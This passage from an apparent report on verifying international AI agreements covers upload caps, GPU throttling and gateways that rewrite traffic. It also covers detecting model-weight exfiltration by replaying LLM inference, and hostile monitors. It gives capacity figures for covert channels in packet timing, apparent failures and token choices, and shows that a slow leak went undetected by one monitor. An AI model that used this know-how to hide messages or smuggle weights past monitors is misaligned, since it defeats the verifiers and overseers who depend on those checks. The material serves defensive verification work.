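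Limits on pod size also go out of date. Scher and Thiergart mention that limiting pods to four chips could prevent the use of very large models, since even eight H100s can't hold the largest Llama 3 model at normal precision. Three of the newer Rubin GPUs can hold that model, so a four-chip limit would no longer prevent its use.

### Caps on data leaving the building

Limiting uploads could also protect a model from theft, because weights, unlike emails or source code, are very large files. Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If the only connection out of a server can carry 100 GB per day, a thief who controls everything inside still needs ten days to remove a 1 TB model. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic's security measures already include such limits.

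At 1 Mb/s, sending 1 TB takes

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 93 days.

At the 0.77 Gb/s that 256 GPUs may need for ordinary answers, the theft would take under three hours. A thief who used the whole allowance would cut off every customer, and someone would notice. But a cap has to leave room for busy periods. If it were set at twice the average flow, the thief could use the spare half and finish in under three hours without delaying any answers.

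In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for a whole company. They estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text per day, roughly the size of a frontier model, so a cap at that level would delay a theft by only about a day. Compressing the answers before sending them would allow a lower cap.

Much of the 0.77 Gb/s consists of identifiers and timestamps around each token, which are easy to remove. If the GPUs sent out only 17-bit token numbers and a computer outside the gateway added the rest, the same answers would need about 6.5 Mb/s. A theft at that rate would take 14 days, which is long enough for an investigation.

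The thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per weight may be enough if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. A 1 TB model with 16-bit weights would shrink to about 63 GB, and the time needed to send it would fall from 14 days to 21 hours. Messages hidden in the timing of permitted packets wouldn't count towards the cap.

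A cap alone is therefore far more effective at protecting a data centre that only trains models than one that runs a popular chatbot. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an intermediate facility with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response, and concludes that it can be built today with proven technologies.

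### Reporting a breach with a passive tap

A passive tap can check the same rules but can only report a breach afterwards. It can count bytes without decrypting anything. It can usually also compare the addresses in packet headers with the approved list, although the operator could falsify those addresses.

A late report is often good enough for enforcing a cap on training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype took readings every 15 seconds and averaged them over five minutes, a short delay compared with a training run that lasts weeks. The prototype used counters on the operator's own machines, so a verifier would have to trust that nobody had altered the counters. A splitter on the cable would provide an independent count.

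The same delay makes a report nearly useless against weight theft. An uncapped 400 Gb/s link would transmit a 1 TB model in 20 seconds, before the first five-minute average was ready.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

When the evidence of a breach is uncertain, the verifier may want a milder response than blocking all traffic. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that slow a GPU while it is running. They intend the circuits for cases where an AI system misbehaves or a person misuses one, but a verifier could also use them against an operator.

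The circuits restrict access to two kinds of small, fast memory inside the GPU: the L2 cache, which serves the whole chip, and the shared memory in each processor core. Ma and Forzani tested the controls in a detailed simulation of an A100. The table shows how much performance fell when they cut each resource to an eighth or made the cache's response time eight times longer.

| Control | How it works | Loss in prefill | Loss in decoding |
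|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Keeps new data out of most of the cache | 80% | 3% |
| Cache latency | Holds each request for extra clock cycles | 3% | 80% |
| Cache bandwidth | Limits how often the cache can respond | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory access | Lets fewer sections of the memory respond at once | 63% | 17% |

Each control needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible number on a modern GPU. The circuits can change level in one clock cycle, and in prefill the slowdown takes full effect within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. Reducing the cache size takes longest, because old data stay in the cache until new data replace them. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error.)

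The controls had much less effect on most of the six non-AI programs that Ma and Forzani simulated, including scientific and graphics software. Switching off processor cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program.

The design would need new chips, and it assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits. The signal that triggers the slowdown would also need protection. In a flexHEG system, the guarantee processor could send that signal.

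Slowing the chips limits how much computation a secret run can complete during an investigation. In the earlier example, a secret run on a tenth of 100,000 H100s completed 4.8 × 10^24 operations during the two weeks the two sides spent ruling out a technical fault. At a fifth of normal speed, it would have completed about 10^24. But the verifier might not know which tenth of the cluster to slow, and if it slowed the whole cluster for two weeks, an innocent operator would lose about 27 million GPU-hours. At half speed, the operator would lose 17 million GPU-hours, and the secret run would complete 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

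The difference between prefill and decoding suggests a way to limit training with less effect on the chatbot's speed. Training resembles prefill because both multiply large matrices, so a smaller cache would probably slow training too, although Ma and Forzani simulated only inference. In DeepSeek's arrangement, about 26 of every 32 servers only decode. A verifier could permanently restrict the cache on those servers, which might slow the chatbot by only a few percent while making the servers poor at training. This would work only if each server handled a limited number of requests at once, because decoding in the simulations began to behave like prefill somewhere between 512 and 1,024 simultaneous requests.

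## Hidden channels and the gateway that rewrites traffic

A bandwidth cap limits the bytes that leave a data centre, but a packet can carry information beyond its contents. The sending computer freely chooses some of the values in the packet's header and when to send the packet. If a machine inside the data centre and one outside share a code based on these choices, they can use ordinary traffic as a hidden channel.

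Copying the traffic doesn't close that channel. An optical splitter lets the original light continue, so the message has left before anyone examines the copy. Examining the copy may not reveal the message either, because many header values ought to be random, and nobody can tell a random number from an encrypted message of the same length.

An inline device can destroy a hidden message without recognising it, by replacing every free value and releasing every packet on its own schedule. This does little harm to traffic that carries no message. No passive tap can do this, which is the best argument for an inline device at the edge. nacicankaya adds that a short delay matters less at the edge than inside the data centre.

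### From Simmons's prisoners to NetWarden

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published a problem about two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can exchange letters only through a warden, who reads every one. Their letters therefore have to look harmless. Researchers later used the term "active warden" for a device that also alters the messages it passes on. Fisk and others built one in software for internet traffic in 2003, but such software was too slow for fast links and mostly worked on recordings or small samples.

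*NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020) moved most of the work into a programmable network switch with 32 100 Gb/s ports. In laboratory tests, the switch forwarded 99.98 Gb/s per port while rewriting headers. The defences added between 3 and 101 nanoseconds of delay, and the switch could track 200,000 connections. NetWarden closed three of the four kinds of header channel tested and cut the fourth from 16 bits per packet to 2. It also disturbed packet timing so much that a receiver trying to read a message from the timing did no better than guessing.

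Disturbing the timing can slow transfers, because TCP, the protocol that manages most internet connections, sends data more slowly when replies take longer to arrive. A simple version of the defence cut the speed of one long transfer by 25%. The full version sent some acknowledgements early to make up for the delay, and the average transfer time changed by only 0.06%.

Xing and colleagues' NetWarden assumes that everyone trusts the device, and it does not cover attackers who put stolen data in the contents of packets. Both limits matter for AI verification, because an operator and a verifier would not both trust the same device, and an operator who wanted to export a model could send it in the packet contents.

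### A packet's way through the gateway

The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is an active warden for two sides that don't trust each other.

The gateway sits directly behind the server that decrypts incoming traffic, so it handles answers before that server encrypts them. The operator can run any software on that server, because the server receives only what the gateway has let through.

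If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, its choice of encryption keys could be another way to send a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues suggest the two sides could generate these keys jointly.

The gateway next cleans the headers. It sets padding, which has no function beyond filling up a packet, to zero. Other fields must contain some value, but almost any value will do. When a computer opens a connection, for example, it picks a port number, which the other side uses to address its replies. A data centre typically has 28,232 numbers to choose from, so each choice could carry

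log₂(28,232) ≈ 15 bits.

The gateway replaces the chosen number with a random one.

A reply to the new number would then get lost, so the gateway needs a table of each original number and its replacement. It keeps one table for connections that outsiders open and another for connections that the data centre opens. TCP needs more work because it numbers the data it sends, starting from a value that the sender picks. If the gateway changes a starting value of 5,000 to 91,000, it has to add 86,000 to the number on every later packet and subtract 86,000 from every returning acknowledgement.

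Each connection takes about 200 bytes in these tables. Cankaya and colleagues expect a data centre to have on the order of a thousand connections open at once, which seems low unless its servers bundle many users' answers into each connection. They assume that 100,000 GPUs produce 200 million tokens per second. If each user receives 10 to 100 tokens per second, the data centre is serving 2 million to 20 million users at the same time. With one connection per user, the tables would need up to 4 GB and at least ten times as many entries as NetWarden could hold. A large site would probably divide the tables among many gateways, perhaps one per pod.

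After cleaning the headers, the gateway holds the packets briefly (10 milliseconds in the paper's example) and sends them out on a fixed schedule at the link's full speed. It also generates a new light signal, so it doesn't pass on any irregularities in the original.

The gateway hashes only the contents of the packets. nacicankaya estimates that including the headers would roughly triple the verifier's storage.

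The verifier could recover text from the hashes if each hash covered too little of it. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every token in advance and look up any hash that covered just one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could hash all plausible sequences of up to six tokens in a month. Hashing 100 packets together would make such guessing infeasible.

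### Random numbers that neither side controls

The gateway needs a source for its replacement values. A fixed public rule would close the channel, and anyone could check that the gateway had followed it. But TCP relies on unpredictable numbers to keep strangers from taking over a connection, so a public rule would expose users to attack. If the operator supplied the values, it could put its messages in them. If the verifier supplied them, a dishonest gateway could use them to send the operator's secrets to the verifier.

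Cankaya and colleagues therefore use a coin-flip protocol, in which both sides contribute to every value:

1. Each side generates a long list of random numbers and gives the other side a hash of it.
2. Once both have exchanged hashes, they reveal their lists, and each checks the other's list against the hash.
3. They combine the lists bit by bit, writing 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.
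4. The gateway uses the combined numbers in order, and each side checks the outgoing headers against them through its own optical splitter.

The hashes stop either side from changing its list after reading the other's. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one list is random, so each side only has to trust its own. A side that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its list, but the other side would notice. The two sides prepare the numbers in bulk, so packets don't have to wait for them.

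### The evidence so far

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in Python but have not tested it in hardware. The simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 Gb/s, about 2,600 times as much. Python is slow, so this result is weak evidence of how fast a purpose-built device could run. As precedents, they cite NetWarden and Google's Espresso system, in which a single ordinary server processes 37 Gb/s in software.

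NetWarden is a better precedent for rewriting headers than for holding packets. It rewrote headers at full speed in the switch, but it sent the packets it needed to hold to a separate server, which could accept only 4.5 Gb/s. Xing and colleagues traced this limit to the packet-capture software and expected that a faster connection could raise it. But the Secure Gateway Device would hold all of the traffic, not just some of it as NetWarden did.

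The gateway also does little to stop hidden information from getting in. Users' prompts can contain anything, so an operator could hide instructions in them. A gateway could in principle reword prompts without changing their meaning, but this might make the answers worse, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it for later research. Their design focuses on stopping the results of secret work from getting out.

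### How much could still get out

Even a working gateway would leave some capacity for hidden communication. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block all of it is probably futile, so they estimate how much would remain.

Timing is one source. A 100 Gb/s link can send 125 MB in 10 milliseconds, or 625,000 packets of 200 bytes each. If the operator controls how many packets leave in each 10-millisecond window, the count could carry

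log₂(625,000) ≈ 19 bits per window,

which is about 1,900 bits per second for each link.

The order of the packets could carry far more hidden data, because the operator controls all the connections and can mix their packets in many ways. The paper gives no figure for this, but if every packet in a window were distinguishable, the upper limit would be log₂(625,000!), or about 11 million bits per window. The gateway would therefore send a fixed number of packets for each connection in each window, in an order it sets itself. The operator could then vary only the times when connections open and close.

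Apparent failures are another source. An answer sometimes breaks off because hardware has failed, and an outsider can't tell whether the failure was real. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs would have

200,000 × 24 ÷ 50,000 = 96 failures per day.

If an answer can have up to 8,000 tokens, where it stops could carry log₂(8,000) ≈ 13 bits. This gives about 1,250 bits per day if the operator doesn't raise the failure rate, which the verifier could monitor. The estimate uses a failure rate from training because Cankaya and colleagues found no figures for inference.

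The largest source is the text of the answers. Cankaya and colleagues assume that 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second and that each token can carry 0.1 bits without failing a later check:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

Sending a 1 TB model at this rate would take 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. The table compares this with the other two sources and also includes a 2,048-bit encryption key, which the attacker in the NetWarden tests was trying to steal.

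| Source | Estimated capacity | Time to send a 2,048-bit key | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet counts, before further limits | 1,900 bits per second per link | about 1 second | about 130 years |
| Apparent failures | 1,250 bits per day | 1.6 days | about 18 million years |
| Model outputs | 40 million bits per second | under a millisecond | 2.3 days |

A ban on exporting model weights therefore depends almost entirely on the last row. The first two rows matter for short secrets, such as a key or the result of a hidden computation.

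The 2.3 days is a worst case in which every GPU answers users at full speed around the clock and the operator controls every answer. Such a cluster would produce about 74 TB of token numbers per day, while OpenAI's entire service produces an estimated 1 TB of text. A quieter data centre would leak more slowly. But if a thief could first compress the weights 16-fold, which preliminary research suggests is possible, the worst case would fall to about three and a half hours.

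### Why copying and rewriting both fail on model outputs

The gateway can change a connection's port number without affecting users, but it has to pass on the words in an answer unchanged because users care about them. A passive tap records the same words and hashes them correctly, but neither device can detect whether the model would have produced those words without interference.

Replaying the work can show this, but only if the replay leaves no room for choice. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software then picks one partly at random. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which a program always generates the same sequence. A verifier with the seed can repeat the draw. (The operator must not be free to pick the seed, or that choice could carry a message too.)

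Small rounding differences can still change the result when two tokens have almost the same score. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) found that repeating the draw with the same seed reproduced more than 98% of tokens. Where a token differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. The verifier has to accept these differences, so an operator can hide data in the choice between candidates.

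The 0.1-bit figure comes from Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. One of the models they tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so an unchecked token could carry up to log₂(151,936) ≈ 17 bits. Their check reduced this to less than 0.5% of that capacity, or about 0.1 bits. The body of the paper gives the false-alarm rate as 0.01%, but the abstract gives 1%.

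Rinberg and colleagues present this as good protection because it would extend the theft of a 1 TB model from about a day to more than 200 days. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from the same result that the theft would take less than three days. The estimates differ because Rinberg and colleagues assume about 1 TB of traffic per day, while the fully used cluster produces 74 times as much.

### Detecting small deviations

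A verifier can do better by combining evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested this on four models with about 3 billion to 32 billion weights. Honest replays had mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, and 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one, so a verifier that raised an alarm at every mismatch would often accuse honest operators.

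Their monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by a factor that is above 1 if the answer has a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, provided the prompts, model and equipment stay the same as during calibration.

The monitor caught attackers who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. But in an AI agreement, the operator runs the software and would normally know the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also simulated attackers who know the seed and can use it to make their changes resemble rounding errors. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token every time within 250 answers. It never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which produces three times as many mismatches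 when there is no attack.

At 0.030 bits per token, the 200,000-GPU cluster would leak 12 Mb/s, or a 1 TB model in about eight days. A verifier could examine far more than 250 answers in that time, but the experiment doesn't show how many it would need.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier check with a rule that raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. This rule missed every attacker without the seed and raised alarms on nearly all honest traffic. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time, so the test shows a weakness of this simple alarm rule but doesn't overturn their capacity estimate.

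### Making answers exactly repeatable

If a replay had to match exactly, the operator would have no tolerance to use, and the verifier could treat any unexplained difference as a failed challenge. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for checking AI services by repeating their work, requires exact matches for this reason, warning that even one stray bit would make honest and dishonest disagreements hard to tell apart.

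Much of the variation comes from changes in the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, because these changes can affect the order in which the GPU adds numbers. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that give the same result for any batch size. 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion weights gave identical outputs with these kernels. Sources disagree about how much the kernels reduce throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a reduction of about 61.5%, which fell to about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, improved the method. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports about 20%.

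Newer systems have made repeatable answers more practical. DeepSeek reported in April 2026 that its V4 models use kernels that produce repeatable results with minimal overhead, which shows that the approach works in large production models. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates tokens in the ordinary way, recomputes them in a fixed arrangement, and releases them to the user only if the two results match. If they don't, the server goes back and generates the tokens again.

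*Vosti* (Lentz and Zhuo, 2026) goes further and presents an inference program with a formal proof that batching and memory management cannot change its results, as long as the model and configuration stay the same. When the work is mostly generating tokens, the program is about as fast as the repeatable mode of vLLM, a widely used inference program.

Vosti could also make checking faster. A verifier already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times faster than generating them one by one. In ordinary software, processing tokens together changes the rounding. Vosti's results don't depend on how many tokens it processes together, so a verifier could in principle use the faster method and still check them exactly.

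Cankaya's approach does not change the operator's software. He found that ordinary inference programs already give identical results if the replay uses the setup and batch sizes the operator logged. Logging the batch size adds only one number per step. Some models with compressed integer weights were exceptions, because their software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

The verifier may not have the same chips, and different chips can round differently. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) give a short multiplication whose exact answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0. They worked out how the matrix circuits in three generations of Nvidia chips round numbers and reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary CPU. Cankaya did the same for a complete language model with 4 billion weights.

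He estimates that a CPU-only facility could afford such checks. Replaying 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Three modern server CPUs could do this in a day at their normal speed. Imitating a GPU's rounding slows them at least tenfold, so the facility would need about 30. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. Neither the emulator nor Cankaya's experiments covered training or chips from other manufacturers.

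Kernels that give the same result for every batch size also have a drawback for verification, because they remove evidence of how many requests the GPU processed together. With ordinary kernels, the rounding in an answer can reveal that number, which could expose undeclared requests in the same batch. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require operators to use kernels whose rounding depends on batch size, and to log the batch size.

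The gateway could also choose the tokens. In another proposal by Cankaya and colleagues, the accelerators would send it scores for about 50 candidate tokens, and the gateway would add a little noise, pick one and send back that token's number. The noise would mask the rounding differences. The exchange would add only microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds, but the scores from 200,000 GPUs would total about 80 GB/s. The gateway would also become part of the computation, because the model can't start on the next token until it has the gateway's choice.

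## Who has to trust the monitor

A gateway that chooses a chatbot's tokens could also corrupt the chatbot's output or halt it. Under an international agreement, a rival state may have designed or built the gateway, but it has to leave the device in a building that the operator controls. The operator would want to open the device to look for hidden functions, while the verifier would want it to stay closed.

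### What a hostile monitor could do

nacicankaya considers verifiers who use the monitor to steal secrets, damage the operator's cluster or "poison" a training run, which means altering it so that the model turns out worse or learns something its developer didn't intend. The monitor's position determines which of these attacks are possible.

| Harm | Passive tap | Gateway at the edge | Interlock at the accelerator |
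|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking secrets | Yes, over its link to the verifier | Yes, over that link or in the traffic it forwards | Yes, including weights it reads before encrypting them |
| Altering the work | No | Yes, by changing prompts, answers, commands or software updates | Yes, by changing training data, gradients or instructions |
| Shutting down the work | No | Yes, by cutting the site off | Yes, by withholding data from the accelerator |

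The optical isolator keeps the tap's light out of the live fibre, so even a tap with hidden circuits can't directly change a gradient or take a rack offline. If the accelerators depend on expiring licences, the tap could still contribute to a shutdown by sending false reports that give the verifier a pretext for refusing the next licence.

An interlock could do much more damage, especially if its enclosure is built to destroy the accelerator when someone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that apply excessive voltage to the chip, or nanothermite, which releases intense heat on the chip's surface. A hidden command that triggered either mechanism could destroy a data centre's accelerators without any break-in.

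The verifier worries mainly about what happens inside the operator's building. nacicankaya expects a dishonest operator to try forging, dropping or delaying the tap's reports, installing malicious firmware, or tampering with the hardware. To prevent this, the tap could sign each hash with a private key and sit inside a tamper-evident case watched by cameras. But sealing the tap also makes it harder for the operator to find out what it really does.

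### Watching what the monitor sends

Sending only hashes sounds safe, but a hash looks like a random number, and so does an encrypted secret, so a compromised tap could send one in place of the other. In Cankaya and colleagues' example of 200 million one-token packets per second, with 100 packets in each hash, the taps send

2 million hashes/s × 32 bytes = 64 MB/s.

At 17 bits per token, that is enough to carry about a seventh of everything the chatbot writes.

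Cankaya and colleagues put a splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier, so that the operator can check every bit against hashes it recomputes itself. Each block of data has exactly one correct hash, so the hash values can't carry a hidden message.

Signatures need more care because the operator can't recompute them without the tap's private key, and many signature schemes include a random number that could carry a message. The two sides would need a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each hash.

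A compromised tap could also send a message through the timing or order of correct hashes, or through slight changes in the light. nacicankaya proposes fixing the order to match the original traffic and delivering the hashes in batches at set intervals. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator's own device on the link receives the hashes and resends them with a new light signal and new timing. Because this device could alter the hashes, the verifier's processor receives a copy of the device's output through another splitter and compares it with the hashes the processor sent.

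With this arrangement, each side has to trust only its own processors. Both sides still rely on the splitters and isolators, but these contain no software and are much easier to inspect than a chip. The operator's device could also check each batch before sending it on. Otherwise the operator would discover a false hash only after the hash had left, and a single 256-bit hash is long enough to carry an encryption key.

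In nacicankaya's design for the links between groups of servers, a selector reads one random fibre at a time. An operator that saw each hash immediately could work out which fibre the selector was reading and send secret traffic over the others. This is another reason to deliver the hashes in batches, after the selector has moved on.

If the taps on these links keep sampled tensors instead of hashes, they hold pieces of the operator's secrets. The two sides would then need storage that both trust, and representatives of both would have to be present when someone collects the data.

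### Guessing what a hash covers

Even a tap that works as intended can leak secrets if each hash covers so little text that the verifier can guess it (a dictionary attack).

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how far this could go. Specialised Bitcoin-mining chips can compute about 200 trillion hashes per second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 200,000ⁿ possible sequences of n tokens, so a month of guessing covers sequences up to

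n = log(5.2 × 10²⁰) ÷ log(200,000) ≈ 3.9 tokens.

Real text is more predictable than that. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, the limit rises to

n = log(5.2 × 10²⁰) ÷ log(1,000) ≈ 6.9 tokens.

The table shows how long one such chip would need to try every possibility.

| Tokens per hash | 200,000 choices for each token | 1,000 choices for each token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 seconds | 5 microseconds |
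| 4 | 93 days | 5 milliseconds |
| 5 | 51,000 years | 5 seconds |
| 7 | 2 × 10¹⁵ years | 58 days |
| 10 | 10³¹ years | 160 million years |

Buying 1,000 chips raises the limit for unpredictable text only from 3.9 to 4.5 tokens. The estimate also favors the attacker, because a chip built to hash these longer messages would probably be 10 to 100 times slower than a Bitcoin miner.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens in each message, which means users would see the answer appear several words at a time. The alternative, the 100-packet block, works even with one token per packet.

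The 100-packet block looks much safer than the other remedy. A verifier with a good language model of its own could often narrow the next token down to far fewer than 1,000 choices. With ten choices per token, a month of guessing would cover 20 tokens, but guessing 100 tokens would still be infeasible.

Some text is predictable enough to guess even when it is long. A chatbot may refuse thousands of requests with the same sentence, and a verifier that already has a copy of a document could check whether it passed through the tap. Mixing many users' packets in one block makes this harder, because the verifier has to guess all of them at once.

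Unpredictable data in the messages would also make them harder to guess from their hashes. The timestamps in OpenAI's streaming format add little unpredictability, because they are in whole seconds and the verifier records when each hash arrives. A long random identifier would make guessing infeasible, but an operator loses this protection if it strips out the identifiers to save storage or meet a tight bandwidth cap.

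### Checking an inline device from both sides

Watching the link to the verifier doesn't show whether an inline device has changed the traffic it forwards, so nacicankaya proposes that the operator put its own passive taps before and after the verifier's gateway. Each packet's contents should be identical at both taps, with only the agreed changes to headers and timing.

These taps are passive, so they can reveal sabotage only after it happens. An altered prompt will already have reached the model by the time the operator finds the difference. The operator can sign software updates and commands, and have its servers check the signatures before accepting them. The taps can't prevent a shutdown, but they provide evidence of which device stopped the traffic.

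The same method could work for an interlock on a network card with optical links on both sides, although the operator would have to compare far more data. It doesn't work for an interlock inside an accelerator's package, because there is no fibre to split. The operator has to trust that interlock's circuits, or have some other reason to believe they do only what the design specifies.

### Chips that rivals could share

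Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to increase trust in the guarantee processor, the part of a flexHEG system that checks whether the rules are followed. Its designers could publish the design, and inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The designers could also use reconfigurable chips (FPGAs). Finally, several manufacturers could each supply a processor, with all the processors running the same instructions and voting on what to do.

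Publishing a design doesn't prove it is harmless. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though both were public. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from rival states justify every design choice to one another, and perhaps design some parts together from scratch. They think the secure enclosure needs this most, because engineers can mathematically verify software and circuits more easily than physical defences.

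The chip also has to match the design. Baker and colleagues note that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres wide, so removing and scanning the layers one by one could be too slow. Inspectors could speed this up by working on several samples in parallel or scanning only the security circuits. They also need to check the chip's performance, because if the designer understated its speed, the operator would have spare computing power that the verifier didn't know about.

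Aarne and Petrie also want oversight in the factory. Inspectors from each bloc would be on site, machines would need authorisation to produce any other design, and finished chips would go to randomly chosen testing centres. About one device in 1,000 would undergo detailed testing and imaging. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of picking at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

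Sampling devices is useful against a plan to cheat on a huge training run, which needs many compromised devices. A thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model, and the chance of sampling that device is 0.1%. Assigning devices to customers at random would stop an operator from buying a whole batch that it had compromised. Random assignment would do less to prevent sabotage, because a state that planted a flaw in the devices would need only some of them to reach its rival.

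The sampling formula also assumes that imaging reveals the flaw, which it may not. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined attacks from design through manufacturing and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues summarise this result as applying to a highly capable adversary, who could hide a backdoor in a circuit block bought from another company, replace a die during packaging, or alter a chip's dopants, the impurities that determine how transistors behave. Altering dopants can create a flaw without adding a wire or a gate. An update after installation cannot repair such flaws. Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of defence.

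FPGAs avoid part of this problem, because an attacker at the factory doesn't know which circuit the chip will later contain. A German network card, the Infodas SDoT, uses an FPGA that engineers configure in a secure facility after manufacture, and it is approved for German, EU and NATO information classified as secret. This is a precedent for high-security use among allies, but it doesn't show that Russia or China would trust the card.

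Redundant processors let each side rely on its own supplier. In Aarne and Petrie's version for two rival blocs, each bloc makes one processor, all data pass through both, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. A processor rigged to leak data or approve a forbidden job through its output would cause a mismatch. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as the blocs didn't collude.

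But either bloc could then shut down the other's accelerators by making its own processor disagree. Using three processors and requiring only two to agree would prevent this. (Petrie and Aarne's paper gives the required majority as ¾, apparently by mistake.) However, a third maker that neither bloc controlled might be hard to find, and any two makers could outvote the other. With two processors or three, a trusted circuit must compare the outputs. Petrie and Aarne would protect it with an enclosure that both sides trust, or with one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

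### Who may change the rules

A passive tap can have fixed logic, because it only has to copy and hash traffic. If the rules change, the two sides can change the software in the facility that examines the records. A guarantee processor applies the rules itself, so anyone who can update it can decide what the accelerators may do. A chip's designer normally has the authority to sign updates, and Baker and colleagues warn that an agreement would have to prevent abuse of this power.

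In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, the processor accepts a new set of rules only if every member of a small group of approvers has signed it. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs. Each update would expire after, say, three months, to stop operators from keeping old rules or unpatched software. A device without a current update would lock down.

Requiring every approver's signature prevents any one state from adding a hostile rule, but it also lets any approver shut down everyone's accelerators by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips could do this to disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

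Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers extend the life of the existing rules, but the right number is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers must sign, any two can threaten to withhold an extension from the third. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a tamper-resistant processor that refuses to approve two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

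A device could also fall back on basic rules that always allow small computations and approved models. An expired update would then do less harm, but Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions.

They conclude that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one that builds rules into the chips. If one side cheats, the other can stop complying at once, whereas built-in rules might keep restricting its chips while the cheater pulls ahead. But relying only on verification also lets a state leave whenever it likes, which built-in rules are meant to prevent.

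### Shared hardware, or none

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into hardware that rivals can all trust. Harack and colleagues think serious effort could produce special-purpose verification hardware and a mutually verified data centre within a few years. nacicankaya calls a globally trusted supply chain for processors "a monumental logistical challenge" and expects that watching the monitors would allow much faster deployment. *If you can't trust then verify*, a 2026 forum post about this approach, argues that adversaries can agree to physical inspection but probably not to a shared chip.

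The case for avoiding shared chips is strong at the edge of a data centre, where the links are optical, the operator can keep all the data, and each side can check the other's devices with splitters. Ilhan and colleagues' finding strengthens the case, because the design doesn't depend on proving that any chip is free of backdoors. But Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their gateway, and the design assumes that guards and inspectors can rule out every other connection. Each side also needs processors it trusts, which is easier for the United States or China than for a country that imports all its chips.

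The case for shared hardware is stronger inside the accelerator, where the operator has nothing to watch from outside. A state that wants to stop a forbidden computation within a single copper rack may have no alternative. Ilhan and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, since an attacker would have to defeat the design review, the factory inspections and perhaps a rival's second processor. The two approaches can also be combined, and nacicankaya would use trusted chips as an extra layer of defence where they exist, without waiting for them.

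The United States and China can discuss this in the government talks on AI that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about intent, access, verification and security could disrupt the talks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo is an engineering firm that works on such tools, so it has an interest in the outcome.

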